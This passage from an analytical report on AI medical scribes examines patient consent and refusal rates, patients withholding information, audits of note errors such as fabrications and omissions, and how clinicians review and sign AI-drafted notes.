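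Waivers also come with safeguards. An ethics board has to approve the study, whereas a clinic can buy a scribe based on the vendor's assurances. A waiver under US health-privacy rules also generally requires a promise that nobody will reuse the information or pass it on. Some scribe vendors could not make that promise, because they use conversations to develop their products. The comparison therefore gives little support to a clinic that wants to stop asking patients for consent, but the safeguards are a useful model for the duties a clinic should accept even when patients agree.

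### Safeguards without a right to refuse

If a regulator had tested a scribe thoroughly and banned all secondary use, a clinic might say that patients no longer need a choice. Solove would call this paternalistic. He thinks people should have some room to decide for themselves, even badly, and that a law without consent would have to micromanage nearly every use of personal data. O'Neill, despite her doubts, also wants patients to keep what amounts to a veto.

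It is also unclear who would enforce the safeguards. Prictor (2026), in *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes*, wants Australia to follow the United Kingdom, where the health service expects vendors to register scribes as medical devices. But Digital Rights Watch cites a study of 118 products available to UK clinicians. Only nine explicitly claimed the basic device status, and the researcher could find just six of those on the register. Some of the other products may have been registered without advertising it, but a clinic would struggle to tell. The group also says that Australian regulators are overstretched and existing laws go unenforced. It wants regulators to be better funded, but its findings are a reason not to rely on regulators alone.

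A patient who refuses a scribe gets some protection immediately, without waiting for an inspector. But the clinic may then turn the patient away, so Digital Rights Watch asks for a legal right to refuse without losing care, alongside the duties on vendors. It would also forbid anyone, including insurers, to draw conclusions from the absence of a scribe, because they might guess that a patient who switched it off was talking about drugs or mental illness.

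XY refused for that kind of reason. A certified scribe with excellent security would still have recorded the conversation XY wanted to have in private. No regulator could have allowed for that in advance, and the clinic could have found out only by asking XY to explain.

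## What patients understand, accept and withhold

Most patients accept a scribe. Fewer than 10% declined in UCLA Health's trial, and fewer than 1% declined at some other health systems. These low rates are less reassuring in light of research on what patients know and on what they say when no doctor is waiting for an answer. Critics' worries about consent would be mostly misplaced if the patients who accepted had understood the request and could easily have said no.

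### What patients know when they agree

*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed 55 adults in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Forty had heard of AI in healthcare, but only 24 had heard of ambient AI, and six said they understood it very well. Of 13 statements about scribes, the most widely supported was that the clinician should explain how the AI is used. But 13 people said they would rather not be told about it at all.

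Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch GPs, who used a scribe in about half of them. Some of the GPs said they usually did not explain the tool, because explaining it also takes time. Most of the 48 patients interviewed had not noticed the tool or its microphone. According to the paper, all participants gave informed consent to the study, so patients can evidently go through a consent procedure and still not notice the scribe.

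Doctors who do explain the scribe may not know the answers to patients' questions. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, the Toronto study of 17 family physicians, quotes one from a rural walk-in clinic whose patients asked where their data would go and who could see it, usually when they had come about mental or sexual health. The physician did not feel able to answer fully. Some clinics had trained their doctors on the product they endorsed, but most of the physicians had tried out scribes on their own, and their knowledge of how the scribes worked varied. The rural physician needed two to five minutes to introduce the scribe to a new patient, in visits of 10 to 15 minutes.

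Patients may fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions. One told Lawrence and colleagues that if a hospital used the technology, its lawyers and privacy specialists must have approved it after rigorous testing. A physician in the same study asked the product team about storage and learned that the team could keep transcripts for up to a year while studying them to improve the software. The physician was uncomfortable with this answer, which patients won't hear if they don't ask.

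### The New York consent study

Lawrence and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on whether fuller information changes patients' answers. They worked at NYU Langone Health, a large academic health system in New York. In 2024 they contacted 34 clinicians who had taken part in an early scribe pilot. Eighteen agreed to let researchers watch them at work, including when they asked patients for consent, and then interview them. The researchers separately recruited 103 patients who said they had already had a visit with a scribe. They found these patients through Dscout, a research app, and paid each $30 for a 60-minute survey.

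The survey included two sample requests for consent. Of the 103 patients, 84 (81.6%) agreed when given the brief version, which had basic information about the technology. When given the expanded version, which had details of the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement, 57 (55.3%) agreed. That is 27 fewer people, a drop of about a third.

Both percentages come from the same 103 people, so differences between groups cannot explain the drop. But the study was descriptive and did not test each detail separately. Company involvement is a likely cause, since 61 patients (59.2%) did not want the vendor to have their data. The length of the expanded request may also have mattered, because a long list of details can suggest there is something to worry about.

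These figures also don't show how often patients would refuse in a clinic. The paper says that patients "consented", but they were answering an app, not a doctor who was about to examine them. Some of the 46 people who turned down the expanded request would probably have agreed if a doctor had asked, because they trusted the doctor or felt awkward refusing. The sample could mislead in both directions. It probably missed people who had always refused a scribe, and people who sign up to a research app may worry less about their data than most. More than four in five had finished college, and all took the survey in English.

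The study is still good evidence that many people's agreement depends on information the clinic leaves out. Nearly all the patients said it mattered to their decision who had access to the recording (98.1%) and where the audio went (96.1%). A short request like the one Mrs Pell heard doesn't include either piece of information.

Patients were also less comfortable with AI that went beyond note-taking. Sixty-five were comfortable with a scribe that writes routine notes, 44 with AI that helps with treatment plans and 31 with AI that helps with diagnosis. A clinic therefore cannot assume that patients who agreed to the notes would also agree to diagnostic suggestions if its vendor adds them later.

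### How often patients say no

Few health systems publish refusal rates, and the published ones are hard to compare. Kaiser's rate of under 0.5% may include patients who never read the sign about the scribe. UCLA's rate is under 10%, but it is unclear whether that is a share of the patients asked or of all visits. According to the visit counts in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, doctors left the scribe off in about 33,000 of 48,000 visits. If the 10% refers to patients asked, which is the more natural reading, refusals explain at most about 1,700 of those. If it refers to all visits, there could have been up to 4,800 refusals, nearly a quarter of the patients asked. Under either reading, most visits without a scribe were not due to patient refusal.

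Small pilots provide even less evidence of how often patients refuse. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a palliative care pilot, two trainee doctors obtained consent in all 21 cases where they sought it. Even if one patient in ten normally refused, 21 acceptances in a row would not be surprising.

Clinicians also influence the rate by choosing whom to ask. Some of the New York clinicians relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike the scribe. One Toronto physician usually didn't mention it at very sensitive appointments if the patient was new to it, to avoid adding to their stress. The physician seems to have left the scribe off in these cases rather than recorded in secret. An allied health clinician quoted in *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* would probably not use it with patients who have delusions about devices listening to them.

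Doctors are often being kind when they don't ask patients they expect to refuse, but this makes the refusal rate misleadingly low. Suppose 15 of a doctor's 100 patients would refuse. She correctly guesses ten of them and asks only the other 90 patients, of whom five refuse. Her refusal rate is under 6%, although 15% of her patients object.

Researchers who film consultations have avoided this problem by approaching patients one after another. In three such studies, more than one in five patients refused. In *The ‘One in a Million’ study*, 79.3% of eligible patients at 12 practices in the west of England agreed to take part. In *Consent rates for video-recording general practice consultations*, Neal, Ali and colleagues obtained consent from 77.3% of 260 patients. In a Dutch study, *Are patients’ preferences regarding the place of treatment heard and addressed*, 77.6% consented.

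*Refusal of videorecording* reports a surprisingly high level of refusal in a study where a research assistant asked patients for consent while they waited to see their GP. A scribe should meet fewer refusals, because a microphone is less intrusive than a camera and taking part in research does nothing for the patient's own visit. But part of the difference may arise because patients find it easier to refuse a researcher than a doctor.

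Patients may also care as much about who will use a recording as about whether one exists. Of those who agreed to take part in the English study, 89.8% let other researchers use their data, subject to ethical approval. The New York patients, by contrast, were reluctant to share data with a vendor, though the two groups answered different questions.

### What patients hold back

Patients who accept a scribe may still withhold information. In the New York survey, 65 of 103 patients said a scribe would not change how they behaved at a routine physical examination. But 35.0% said they would be likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illicit activity. Most (77.7%) wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

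At the English fracture clinic, 16 of 54 people (29.6%) agreed that they would be less open about their concerns, while 24 disagreed. Most patients there had come about broken bones, so the question may have seemed to have little relevance to them.

These are all predictions, and people often misjudge how they will behave. The Dutch interviews are closer to real behaviour because the patients had just had a recorded visit. Most said they had felt no barrier to discussing sensitive subjects and would be comfortable with the scribe next time. Many expected it to inhibit other people, though, and a few said it might make it slightly harder to talk about psychological problems, which they already found difficult. But patients with something to hide are probably less likely to volunteer for an interview, and 27 of the 75 who first agreed were never interviewed.

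Van Linschoten and colleagues also gave patients a questionnaire after visits with and without the scribe. Scores for communication barriers differed by only 0.03 on a five-point scale. However, most of the interviewed patients hadn't noticed the tool, so they had no reason to withhold anything because of it. The result is therefore little evidence of what patients do once a clinic has told them properly. Clearer disclosure could lead patients to withhold more, which would be a drawback of better consent.

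The Toronto physicians described patients who protected themselves by speaking up about their discomfort. One had agreed to the scribe and later asked the doctor to turn it off. Another did not want a very sensitive matter recorded, even after his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the man minded the data less than somebody else forming an opinion of him. Seven of the 17 physicians described patients who disclosed less freely or had similar reservations. The researchers interviewed no patients, so the explanations are the doctors' own.

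Clinicians can also overestimate how much a scribe inhibits patients. One who treats many people with eating disorders worried that they would share less, and at first was selective about whom to ask. The clinician told the allied health researchers that the scribe "actually hasn't been a barrier", but clinicians can't easily tell when a patient withholds something. UTHealth Houston's *Does Being Recorded Change the Conversation?*, a commentary without data of its own, gives the example of a patient who lost a job, could no longer afford a medicine and stopped taking it three months ago. With a scribe running, the patient might say only "I've missed a few doses." The visit would seem to go smoothly, and the doctor might raise the dose of a drug the patient isn't taking.

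There is decent evidence that a sizeable minority of patients expect to hold back on certain subjects, and some evidence that a few have a scribe switched off for this reason. None of these studies measured how much patients actually withhold when they know about the recording, so the 35% who expected to censor themselves on mental health are not evidence that a third of patients do.

### Who refuses, and what happens to them

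Two surveys disagree about age, and neither is a sound basis for predicting which patients will object. In the English survey, eight of the 21 people aged 60 or over preferred that the clinic not use ambient AI, compared with four of the 18 aged under 45 and none of the 15 aged 45 to 59. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) found more concern among younger patients in California. UC Davis Health patients were surveyed before it introduced a scribe, with 1,893 responding, and 31% of those aged 18 to 30 expected the scribe to harm the visit, compared with 18% of those over 50. Only 64 people were in the younger group.

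Sex shows no clear pattern either. At Stanford Health Care, women were less keen than men to have a scribe again, but in the Dutch filming study, men refused to be filmed more often than women. Neal and colleagues, whose intensive fieldwork included professional interpreters, found no significant difference between white and South Asian patients.

Few scribe studies make an effort to include patients who don't speak English or who live in deprived areas. The New York, Stanford and UC Davis surveys were all in English, and the Dutch practices had few patients from deprived areas. Language also prevents some patients from being offered a scribe at all. One New York physician said that three-quarters of the practice's patients spoke Spanish, which the product did not support.

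Whether patients accept a scribe may depend more on the subject of the visit than on who they are. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) quotes an online post by someone who received a consent form for recording therapy sessions: "It makes me uncomfortable and I declined." Patients who find a scribe acceptable for a knee injury may well decline one in therapy.

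No study here tracked whether patients who refused the scribe received different care. The Toronto researchers suspect that these patients' records may be less complete, and the same would apply to patients whose doctors decide not to ask. That could disadvantage people with sensitive problems. But it is not certain that records made without a scribe are less complete, since the Dutch GPs recorded more examination findings when they wrote the notes themselves.

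Patients who refuse the scribe may also get less of the doctor's attention, because the doctor goes back to typing notes. When UC Davis asked patients about ordinary note-taking, 23% of the comments were complaints that typing made the visit impersonal or distracted the doctor. However, the Dutch questionnaire showed no overall difference in patients' experience, perhaps because those GPs barely typed during consultations.

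Doctors might also treat people who refuse as difficult, as the invented patient XY may have feared. Comparing patients who refuse with those who accept would not show whether doctors do this, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the problems they came with. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found an age difference between patients seen with and without a scribe. Stanford's emergency doctors used one in 18.2% of 10,344 visits, and the median age was 38 for those patients and 41 for the rest.

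### Why a high acceptance rate is ambiguous

When patients say "that's fine" to an AI scribe, the clinic can count willing and reluctant patients alike as accepting it. One patient may agree because she likes the idea of a doctor who looks at her instead of the keyboard. Another may dislike being recorded but agree because he has waited two months for the appointment and doesn't want to start it with an argument.

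*Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some patients want a scribe and others do not. It reports 2,202 survey responses from Stanford patients whose visits had involved a scribe. Clinicians had to tell everyone in the room about the recording, and patients could decline. When asked about another visit with the same clinician, 1,620 (73.6%) said they would want the scribe, 416 (18.9%) said they would not, and the rest did not answer.

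This strongly supports the view that most patients are content. But a clinic that counted only refusals would have recorded all 2,202 patients as accepting, including the 416 who would rather not repeat the experience. Some of them may have agreed happily and then disliked the note or the visit, while others may never have wanted the scribe but agreed anyway. The survey had no question about their reasons, and its response rate is unknown.

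In the UC Davis survey, a similar share of patients (19%) had an unfavourable view, before any of them had experienced the scribe there. In the English survey, 13 of 54 people (24.1%) said they would be unlikely to opt in. The questions differ and all three samples have gaps, but about a fifth of patients seem to have reservations. Recorded refusals are usually well below that. The difference must include people who object too mildly to bother refusing, people who never realized they could refuse, and people who felt unable to. The size of each group is unknown.

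The influence of a doctor's recommendation is also ambiguous. In the English survey, 19 people said it would make them more likely to consent and six said less likely. Those who said more likely may be following the advice of a doctor they trust, which is a reasonable way to decide, or they may find doctors hard to contradict. One New York patient wanted the front desk to ask instead, so that patients would not feel pressured into agreeing.

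Acceptance rates are most ambiguous where the scribe is mandatory. A practice that turns away patients who refuse can report almost perfect acceptance among those it sees. Kobi Leins's child would not appear in its figures, because the appointment never took place.

### A trial that could tell approval from pressure

To test whether patients agree because they want the scribe or because refusing is awkward, researchers could make refusal easier for a randomly chosen group while keeping the scribe the same. Acceptance should be lower in that group if many patients agree because refusing is awkward, and otherwise should barely change.

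The clinic could vary three things independently:

- **The wording:** a short request or a fuller one that covers the vendor, storage and secondary use, with both stating that the patient may refuse.
- **The person asking:** the doctor at the start of the visit, or a member of staff beforehand who does not pass on the patient's reasons.
- **The alternative:** the usual yes-or-no question, or a choice between "use the scribe" and "my doctor writes the notes", with neither option preselected and the same appointment kept for both.

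If 95% of patients accepted the scribe when the doctor asked the usual question, and 93% accepted when a receptionist offered two equal options, the clinic could be fairly confident that its patients approve. If only 75% accepted when the receptionist asked, about a fifth of patients would have been agreeing with the doctor only because of how the clinic asked.

The trial could not let doctors choose which patients to include, and it would have to count patients who cancelled after receiving the request. Afterwards, a few questions about where the recording goes would show whether the fuller wording had improved patients' understanding. If acceptance fell as understanding rose, patients were probably refusing for informed reasons, but if understanding did not rise, the wording may simply have alarmed them.

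Such a trial need not be large. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in acceptance from 95% to 90% would take roughly 430 appointments in each of the two groups, and somewhat more because patients of the same doctor tend to give similar answers. For comparison, UCLA's doctors recorded about 15,000 visits in two months. UCLA has since planned a further analysis of its trial, *Evaluation of Patient Experience in Ambient AI Scribe Encounters* (2025), but good experience scores would not show whether patients had felt free to refuse.

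Researchers should also test when to tell patients about the scribe. At UC Davis, 43% of patients wanted to hear about it when they made the appointment. A participant in the focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to "know about it, think about it, review it" before deciding. Early notice might raise acceptance by removing the surprise, or lower it by giving people time to say no in private.

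Measuring what patients withhold would need a separate trial. Patients willing to be recorded would be randomly assigned to visits with the scribe on or off, and they would know which group they were in. After the visit, they would report in a confidential questionnaire whether they had wanted to raise anything but didn't. Counting sensitive topics in the notes would not work, because a scribe may include remarks that a doctor typing the notes would leave out. The trial would exclude patients who refused to be recorded. They may be the most likely to hold back, so the result would probably understate withholding in a clinic where nobody can refuse.

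## How often notes are wrong and what review catches

Rebecca Green agreed to an AI scribe at her first appointment with a urologist because she did not want to seem difficult. After surgery for kidney stones in March 2026, she read a letter the urologist had sent to her family doctor. It said she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green has never taken them. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a reference to illegal drugs could affect her case.

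The urologist apologized and corrected the letter. She could not tell exactly how the claim had got there, but thought it came from an error in dictation or transcription. The software may have mistaken one word for another or made up the claim. The urologist had sent the letter with the error in it, and Green found it only because she read the letter herself.

### Six kinds of error

Researchers classify errors differently, but most of the errors they find fall into six kinds. The examples below come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) and *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026).

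| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, and the note records an aspirin allergy. |
| Omission | The doctor tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, and the note contains no diagnosis. |
| Wrong speaker | The clinician mentions a drug's side effect, and the note attributes the comment to the patient. |
| Wrong negation | The patient reports inflamed knees, and the note records that she denied any swelling. |
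| Wrong dose or date | The doctor prescribes up to two paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note records half that dose. |
| Unsupported inference | The doctor never mentions benign prostate enlargement, and the draft suggests it as the diagnosis. |

Fox and colleagues also found a mistake that fits none of these. A clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately switched to a wrist brace, and two of the three scribes recorded the thumb splint as fitted. The same mistake would leave Mrs Pell's lisinopril dose recorded as 10 milligrams, even though she corrected it to 20.

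Some fabrications are easy to miss because they look like part of a normal note. Two of the three scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't, yet the note described a rash under the examination heading.

Omissions are harder still to notice, because the doctor has to remember something that the draft doesn't mention. Software also often misses them, even with the full transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI checkers pairs of notes, one complete and one flawed. When the flawed note contained something added or altered, the checkers scored it below the complete one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the checker's design. For omissions, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50%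 for guessing. The checkers did much better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

Four doctors rated the errors that Draper and colleagues found, and judged 5.3% of omissions to be serious, compared with 18.8% of fabrications. Omissions still made up 60% of all the serious errors because they were so common. The scribes most often left out patients' worries and stresses, normal findings, and symptoms that patients had described.

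### What the audits found

The most useful audits of 2025 and 2026 include these three studies and the Auditor General of Ontario's report *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

| Audit | Products and sample | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | Seven products, eight acted GP consultations, 2024–25 | A transcript checked by people | Median of 1 to 6 omissions per consultation, depending on the product |
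| Taylor and colleagues | One product, 356 real notes at UC Davis Health, 2024 | The physician's own memory of the visit | Omissions in 18% of notes, fabrications in 11.5%, a serious error in 5.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three products, 565 notes from 142 staged consultations, 2026 | The transcript, using AI reviewers | At least one verified error in 31.3% of notes |
| Auditor General of Ontario | 20 products, two simulated recordings | The judgement of medical evaluators | 9 products fabricated something, 12 recorded the wrong drug, 17 missed mental health details |

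Draper and colleagues compared seven scribe products, and the University of Melbourne cited their study when it called for patients to be told about scribes. In its summary, the university wrote that half the recordings had factual errors. In the paper, the median number of factual errors per consultation ranged from 0 to 0.5 depending on the product, so "half" seems to describe only the worst products. The university reported the omissions correctly, and no product was free of errors.

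The number of errors in that study varied widely by type of visit. Across the products, the median was five errors for a consultation about a rash and none for one about headaches. The doctor in the headache scenario gave a clear diagnosis and plan, while the rash remained unexplained and needed more tests. A clinic that tries out a scribe on simple visits could therefore underestimate the errors in difficult ones.

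Fox and colleagues tested the most recent products, with notes from June and August 2026, so errors are not confined to early versions. They used an AI model to identify thousands of possible errors, then had two models from different companies try to refute the more important ones. A third model settled disagreements. A physician upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name, sex and visit date. Excluding errors of identity and date, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

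The Ontario test was too small to give an error rate, but its results are worrying because the province had approved all 20 products. Vendors generated the notes offline, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy counted for 4% of the points in the selection process, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still be approved. In its discussion of the audit, the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports a caution from participants that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

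High scores for overall quality are weak evidence of safety, because a clear, useful and well-organized note can still contain the wrong dose. Five of the seven products tested by Draper and colleagues had median scores of at least 45.5 out of 50. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reviewers rated the notes of all six products good or excellent, although every product omitted something.

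### Why the published rates differ so widely

Reported error rates for AI scribes include 2%, 31% and 97%, and all three could be sound, because much of the difference comes from what researchers count. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) cite fabrication rates of about 1% to 3% in *Beyond human ears*. In one study behind this range, doctors labelled nearly 13,000 sentences from AI-written notes and found fabrications in 1.47% of them. If fabrications were spread randomly across sentences, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

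*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* also counts errors per piece of information rather than per note. It reports that a scribe with a camera got 46 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong, or 2%. That is a good result, but the share of notes with an error could be higher, because each note contains many pieces of information.

The measured error rate can depend even more on the standard for calling something an error. Fox and colleagues had the same AI model review the possible errors in 115 notes under two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject any error the model could defensibly refute, and the lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The model flagged 27.8% of the notes under the strict instruction and 96.5% under the lenient one. The strict figure is probably closer to what a busy doctor would worry about,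 though neither is the true rate.

Doctors disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine and agreed only fairly well. Unsupported inferences are particularly open to dispute because many are clinically reasonable. One vendor's research team cut its flagged rate from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting reasonable inferences as supported.

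The error rate depends on what reviewers compare the note with. The UC Davis physicians rated drafts from their own visits, so they could report only the errors they noticed. They counted an omission if they would have included the information themselves, while Draper and colleagues counted any clinical detail missing from the summary. Counting every missing detail is better at finding what doctors forgot, although the UC Davis standard is closer to what they need.

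### How accurate human notes are

Scribes should not have to meet a standard that doctors have never met. Topaz and colleagues cite a study in which about half of the problems patients discussed, and 21% of the interventions, were missing from the record. This was a pilot study of home-care nurses, so it is weak evidence about doctors. Nurses also left some problems out deliberately, because they thought the problems were outside their role or not serious enough to record. An auditor comparing the notes with a transcript might still have counted many of these as omissions.

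Studies comparing AI notes with human notes give mixed results. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested scribes in simulated GP consultations. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes outperform human scribe in RACGP study* (2025) reports that four AI products beat a human scribe on some important measures, in a study of only five consultations. Fox and colleagues cite a larger comparison of 11 AI products with 18 human note-takers, in which blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every measure. They also cite a vendor's study that found fabrications in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits.

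The last comparison has the most informative design because it applied one standard to both kinds of note. It suggests that fabrication existed before scribes but that scribes make it more common. However, the vendor was evaluating its own product, and the comparison used a single yes-or-no question to measure fabrication.

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) point out in *AI Scribes* that tired and overloaded doctors make mistakes too, and that scribes may prevent some of them. A doctor who types her notes late in the evening also relies on memory. A fair audit would therefore compare the notes doctors sign with and without a scribe, but most audits have examined unreviewed drafts.

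### Accents, languages and interpreters

The evidence of unequal accuracy is strongest for speech recognition. Topaz and colleagues add a second study to the home health research that found lower accuracy for Black patients. The language model may correct some of these errors from context, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains in finished notes.

A doctor reading one note at a time cannot tell whether her patients with strong accents get more errors than the rest. The UC Davis physicians reported bias in only four of 356 notes, but finding such a pattern requires comparing groups of patients. Ontario asked vendors to describe how they control bias but did not require test results.

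It is feasible to test whether accent affects the notes. For *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, researchers took transcripts of five consultations and generated versions with every pairing of doctor and patient accents from a set of seven. The words stay the same, so differences in the notes are easier to attribute to accent. In *Are AI scribes safe?* (Shryock, 2025), Maxim Topaz, the lead author of the commentary, advises clinics to demand accuracy figures by race, language and accent in their contracts and to audit their own notes.

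Scribes can also repeat an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors. The first product carried 11 of them into the note, and the second carried 12. Of the ten errors in which the interpreter misreported the patient, the first product repeated eight and the second repeated all ten. Of the ten in which the interpreter misreported the clinician, they repeated only three and two, probably because the recording also contained the clinician's own words in the language of the note.

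Review offers little protection against translation errors made during the visit. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language heard the same wrong translation that the scribe recorded, so the note will match her memory.

Products can also perform poorly in particular languages. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch cardiology clinic where the scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into "patient reports no fun". A cardiologist will spot these errors at once. The same scribe also added advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient described their cancer history. This mistake is more dangerous because it sounds like something a doctor would write.

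Visits with several speakers are another weak point, according to Topaz, and children's appointments often have at least three. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI scribe's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

### What doctors do with the draft

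In the UC Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unchanged, based on the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply figures. The average share of words changed varied by physician, from 1.9% for one to 69.3% for another.

Edit rates can help identify a doctor who has stopped editing altogether, but they don't show how many errors doctors catch. A doctor can read a good draft carefully and change nothing, or rewrite a third of it for style and still miss a wrong dose. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) treats the untouched drafts as a sign that vigilance is slipping. That may be true, but the pilot's physicians also found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated.

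It is also unclear how long doctors spend on review. Topaz cites a large Swedish study in which clinicians reported spending 4.7 minutes on a note, but the measured editing time was 93 seconds. *For the record*, a 2026 review, cites a simulation in which editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes. At that rate, editing 20 notes would take an hour and a half.

More careful review reduces the time a scribe saves. At UCLA, the better of the two products may have saved about 78 seconds per recorded visit. That figure already accounts for any time doctors spent checking drafts, so another 78 seconds of review per draft would have eliminated the saving. This matters most where an employer has already filled the saved time with appointments.

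Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could make review less effective as scribes improve. A doctor who finds an error in every second draft will keep looking, but may start to skim once the scribe has produced 30 correct drafts in a row. Bala notes that Australia's national commission on safety and quality in health care warns clinicians about automation bias in its guidance on scribes.

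This is plausible, but no published experiment seems to have measured it in scribe notes. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, two clinicians accepted 29 of 30 and 16 of 16 possible errors put to them, including all 13 that the AI reviewers had rejected. The accepted errors may all have been real, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a checking system shows them, which would be a related problem.

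Working conditions probably affect review as well. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analysed posts about scribes in clinicians' forums on Reddit. The posts suggest that time pressure, billing demands and poor links with the record system influence whether clinicians correct errors. The posts are anonymous and unverified, and people with strong opinions are more likely to write them, so they can suggest causes but can't show how common those causes are.

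### How many errors remain

The number of signed notes that still contain a serious error is N × e × (1 − d), where N is the number of notes, e is the share of drafts with a serious error, and d is the share of those drafts in which the clinician catches the error during review.

The UC Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes. Physicians rated a sample and found a serious error in 5.3% of it, which suggests that about 400 of the drafts contained one. Nobody seems to have measured what share of these errors clinicians catch when they review an ambient scribe's drafts. The closest figure comes from dictation. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of about 88%. Professional transcriptionists did part of that checking, so a doctor working alone may catch less.

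The table applies this figure and two illustrative ones to the pilot, and to a hypothetical doctor who must use the scribe for 20 visits a day, 220 days a year.

| Share caught (d) | Left in the pilot's 7,545 notes | Left in one doctor's 4,400 notes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (illustrative) | 200 | 117 |
| 88% (from dictation) | 48 | 28 |
| 95% (illustrative) | 20 | 12 |

Even a doctor who catches 95% of serious errors would sign about one note a month that contains one. "Serious" meant that the error could cause harm if nobody corrected it, so these figures don't count injured patients. A colleague or the patient may still notice the error, but it may also be copied into later records.

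The value of e is based on 19 notes, so chance alone makes anything from about 3.4% to 8.2% plausible. It excludes errors that the physicians overlooked, so the true figure in 2024 was probably higher. Newer versions of the product may make fewer errors.

Fewer errors in drafts do not guarantee safer notes. Suppose a vendor halves the share of drafts with serious errors, but doctors relax and miss 20% of those errors instead of 10%. The final notes would contain as many serious errors as before, but a clinic that tracks only draft quality would report a great improvement.

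The errors that remain after review will also differ from those in the drafts. Of the 23 serious errors in the UC Davis sample, seven were omissions. If doctors caught half of the omissions and 90% of the other errors, omissions would make up about two-thirds of the remaining errors. These catch rates are illustrative, but omissions would make up a larger share of errors in signed notes than in drafts whenever doctors caught them less often than other errors.

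### Signing a note from a tool you must use

Under the Australian guidance quoted by Bala, the clinician remains responsible for the signed note even when a scribe wrote it. This rule makes sense because the clinician is normally the only person who both attended the visit and reads the draft before it enters the record. Topaz told Shryock that liability for a harmful error currently falls mostly on clinicians and health care organizations, while vendors usually limit their own liability by contract.

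Holding doctors responsible for errors in the notes is less fair when the scribe is mandatory. The employer then chooses the product, sets the length of appointments and often decides how long to keep the recording, and the number of errors depends partly on those decisions. An employer that requires the scribe should therefore provide paid time to check the notes, measure how often they are wrong, and accept its share of the blame when a doctor had no realistic chance of catching an error.

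Ontario's doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note, and the Auditor General recommended that vendors add this step. The step might prompt some doctors to look again. But a doctor with 20 drafts and five minutes can click a box 20 times without reading the notes, and the record of those clicks would count against her. Confirmation is worth adding, but doctors also need enough time to check the notes.

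A doctor who must use a scribe can still improve her chances of catching its errors. She can review each draft soon after the visit; the UC Davis physicians rated theirs a median of 3.9 hours later. Before opening the draft, she could write down the three or four things that mattered most, then look for each one. This method helped the AI checkers find omissions, though nobody seems to have tested it on doctors. She should then check drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses, and confirm that every examination in the note took place. Draper and colleagues would also check patients' worries, normal findings and reported symptoms.

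The note for a routine blood-pressure visit may need only a minute, while one for a visit with an interpreter or an uncertain diagnosis may be quicker to write by hand. A rule that requires the scribe at every visit takes away the option of writing by hand when the doctor most needs it. If she has no time to read a draft, she should leave it unsigned and tell her employer why. This is hard to do if she already faces discipline over late notes, but signing unread text puts both her and the patient at risk.

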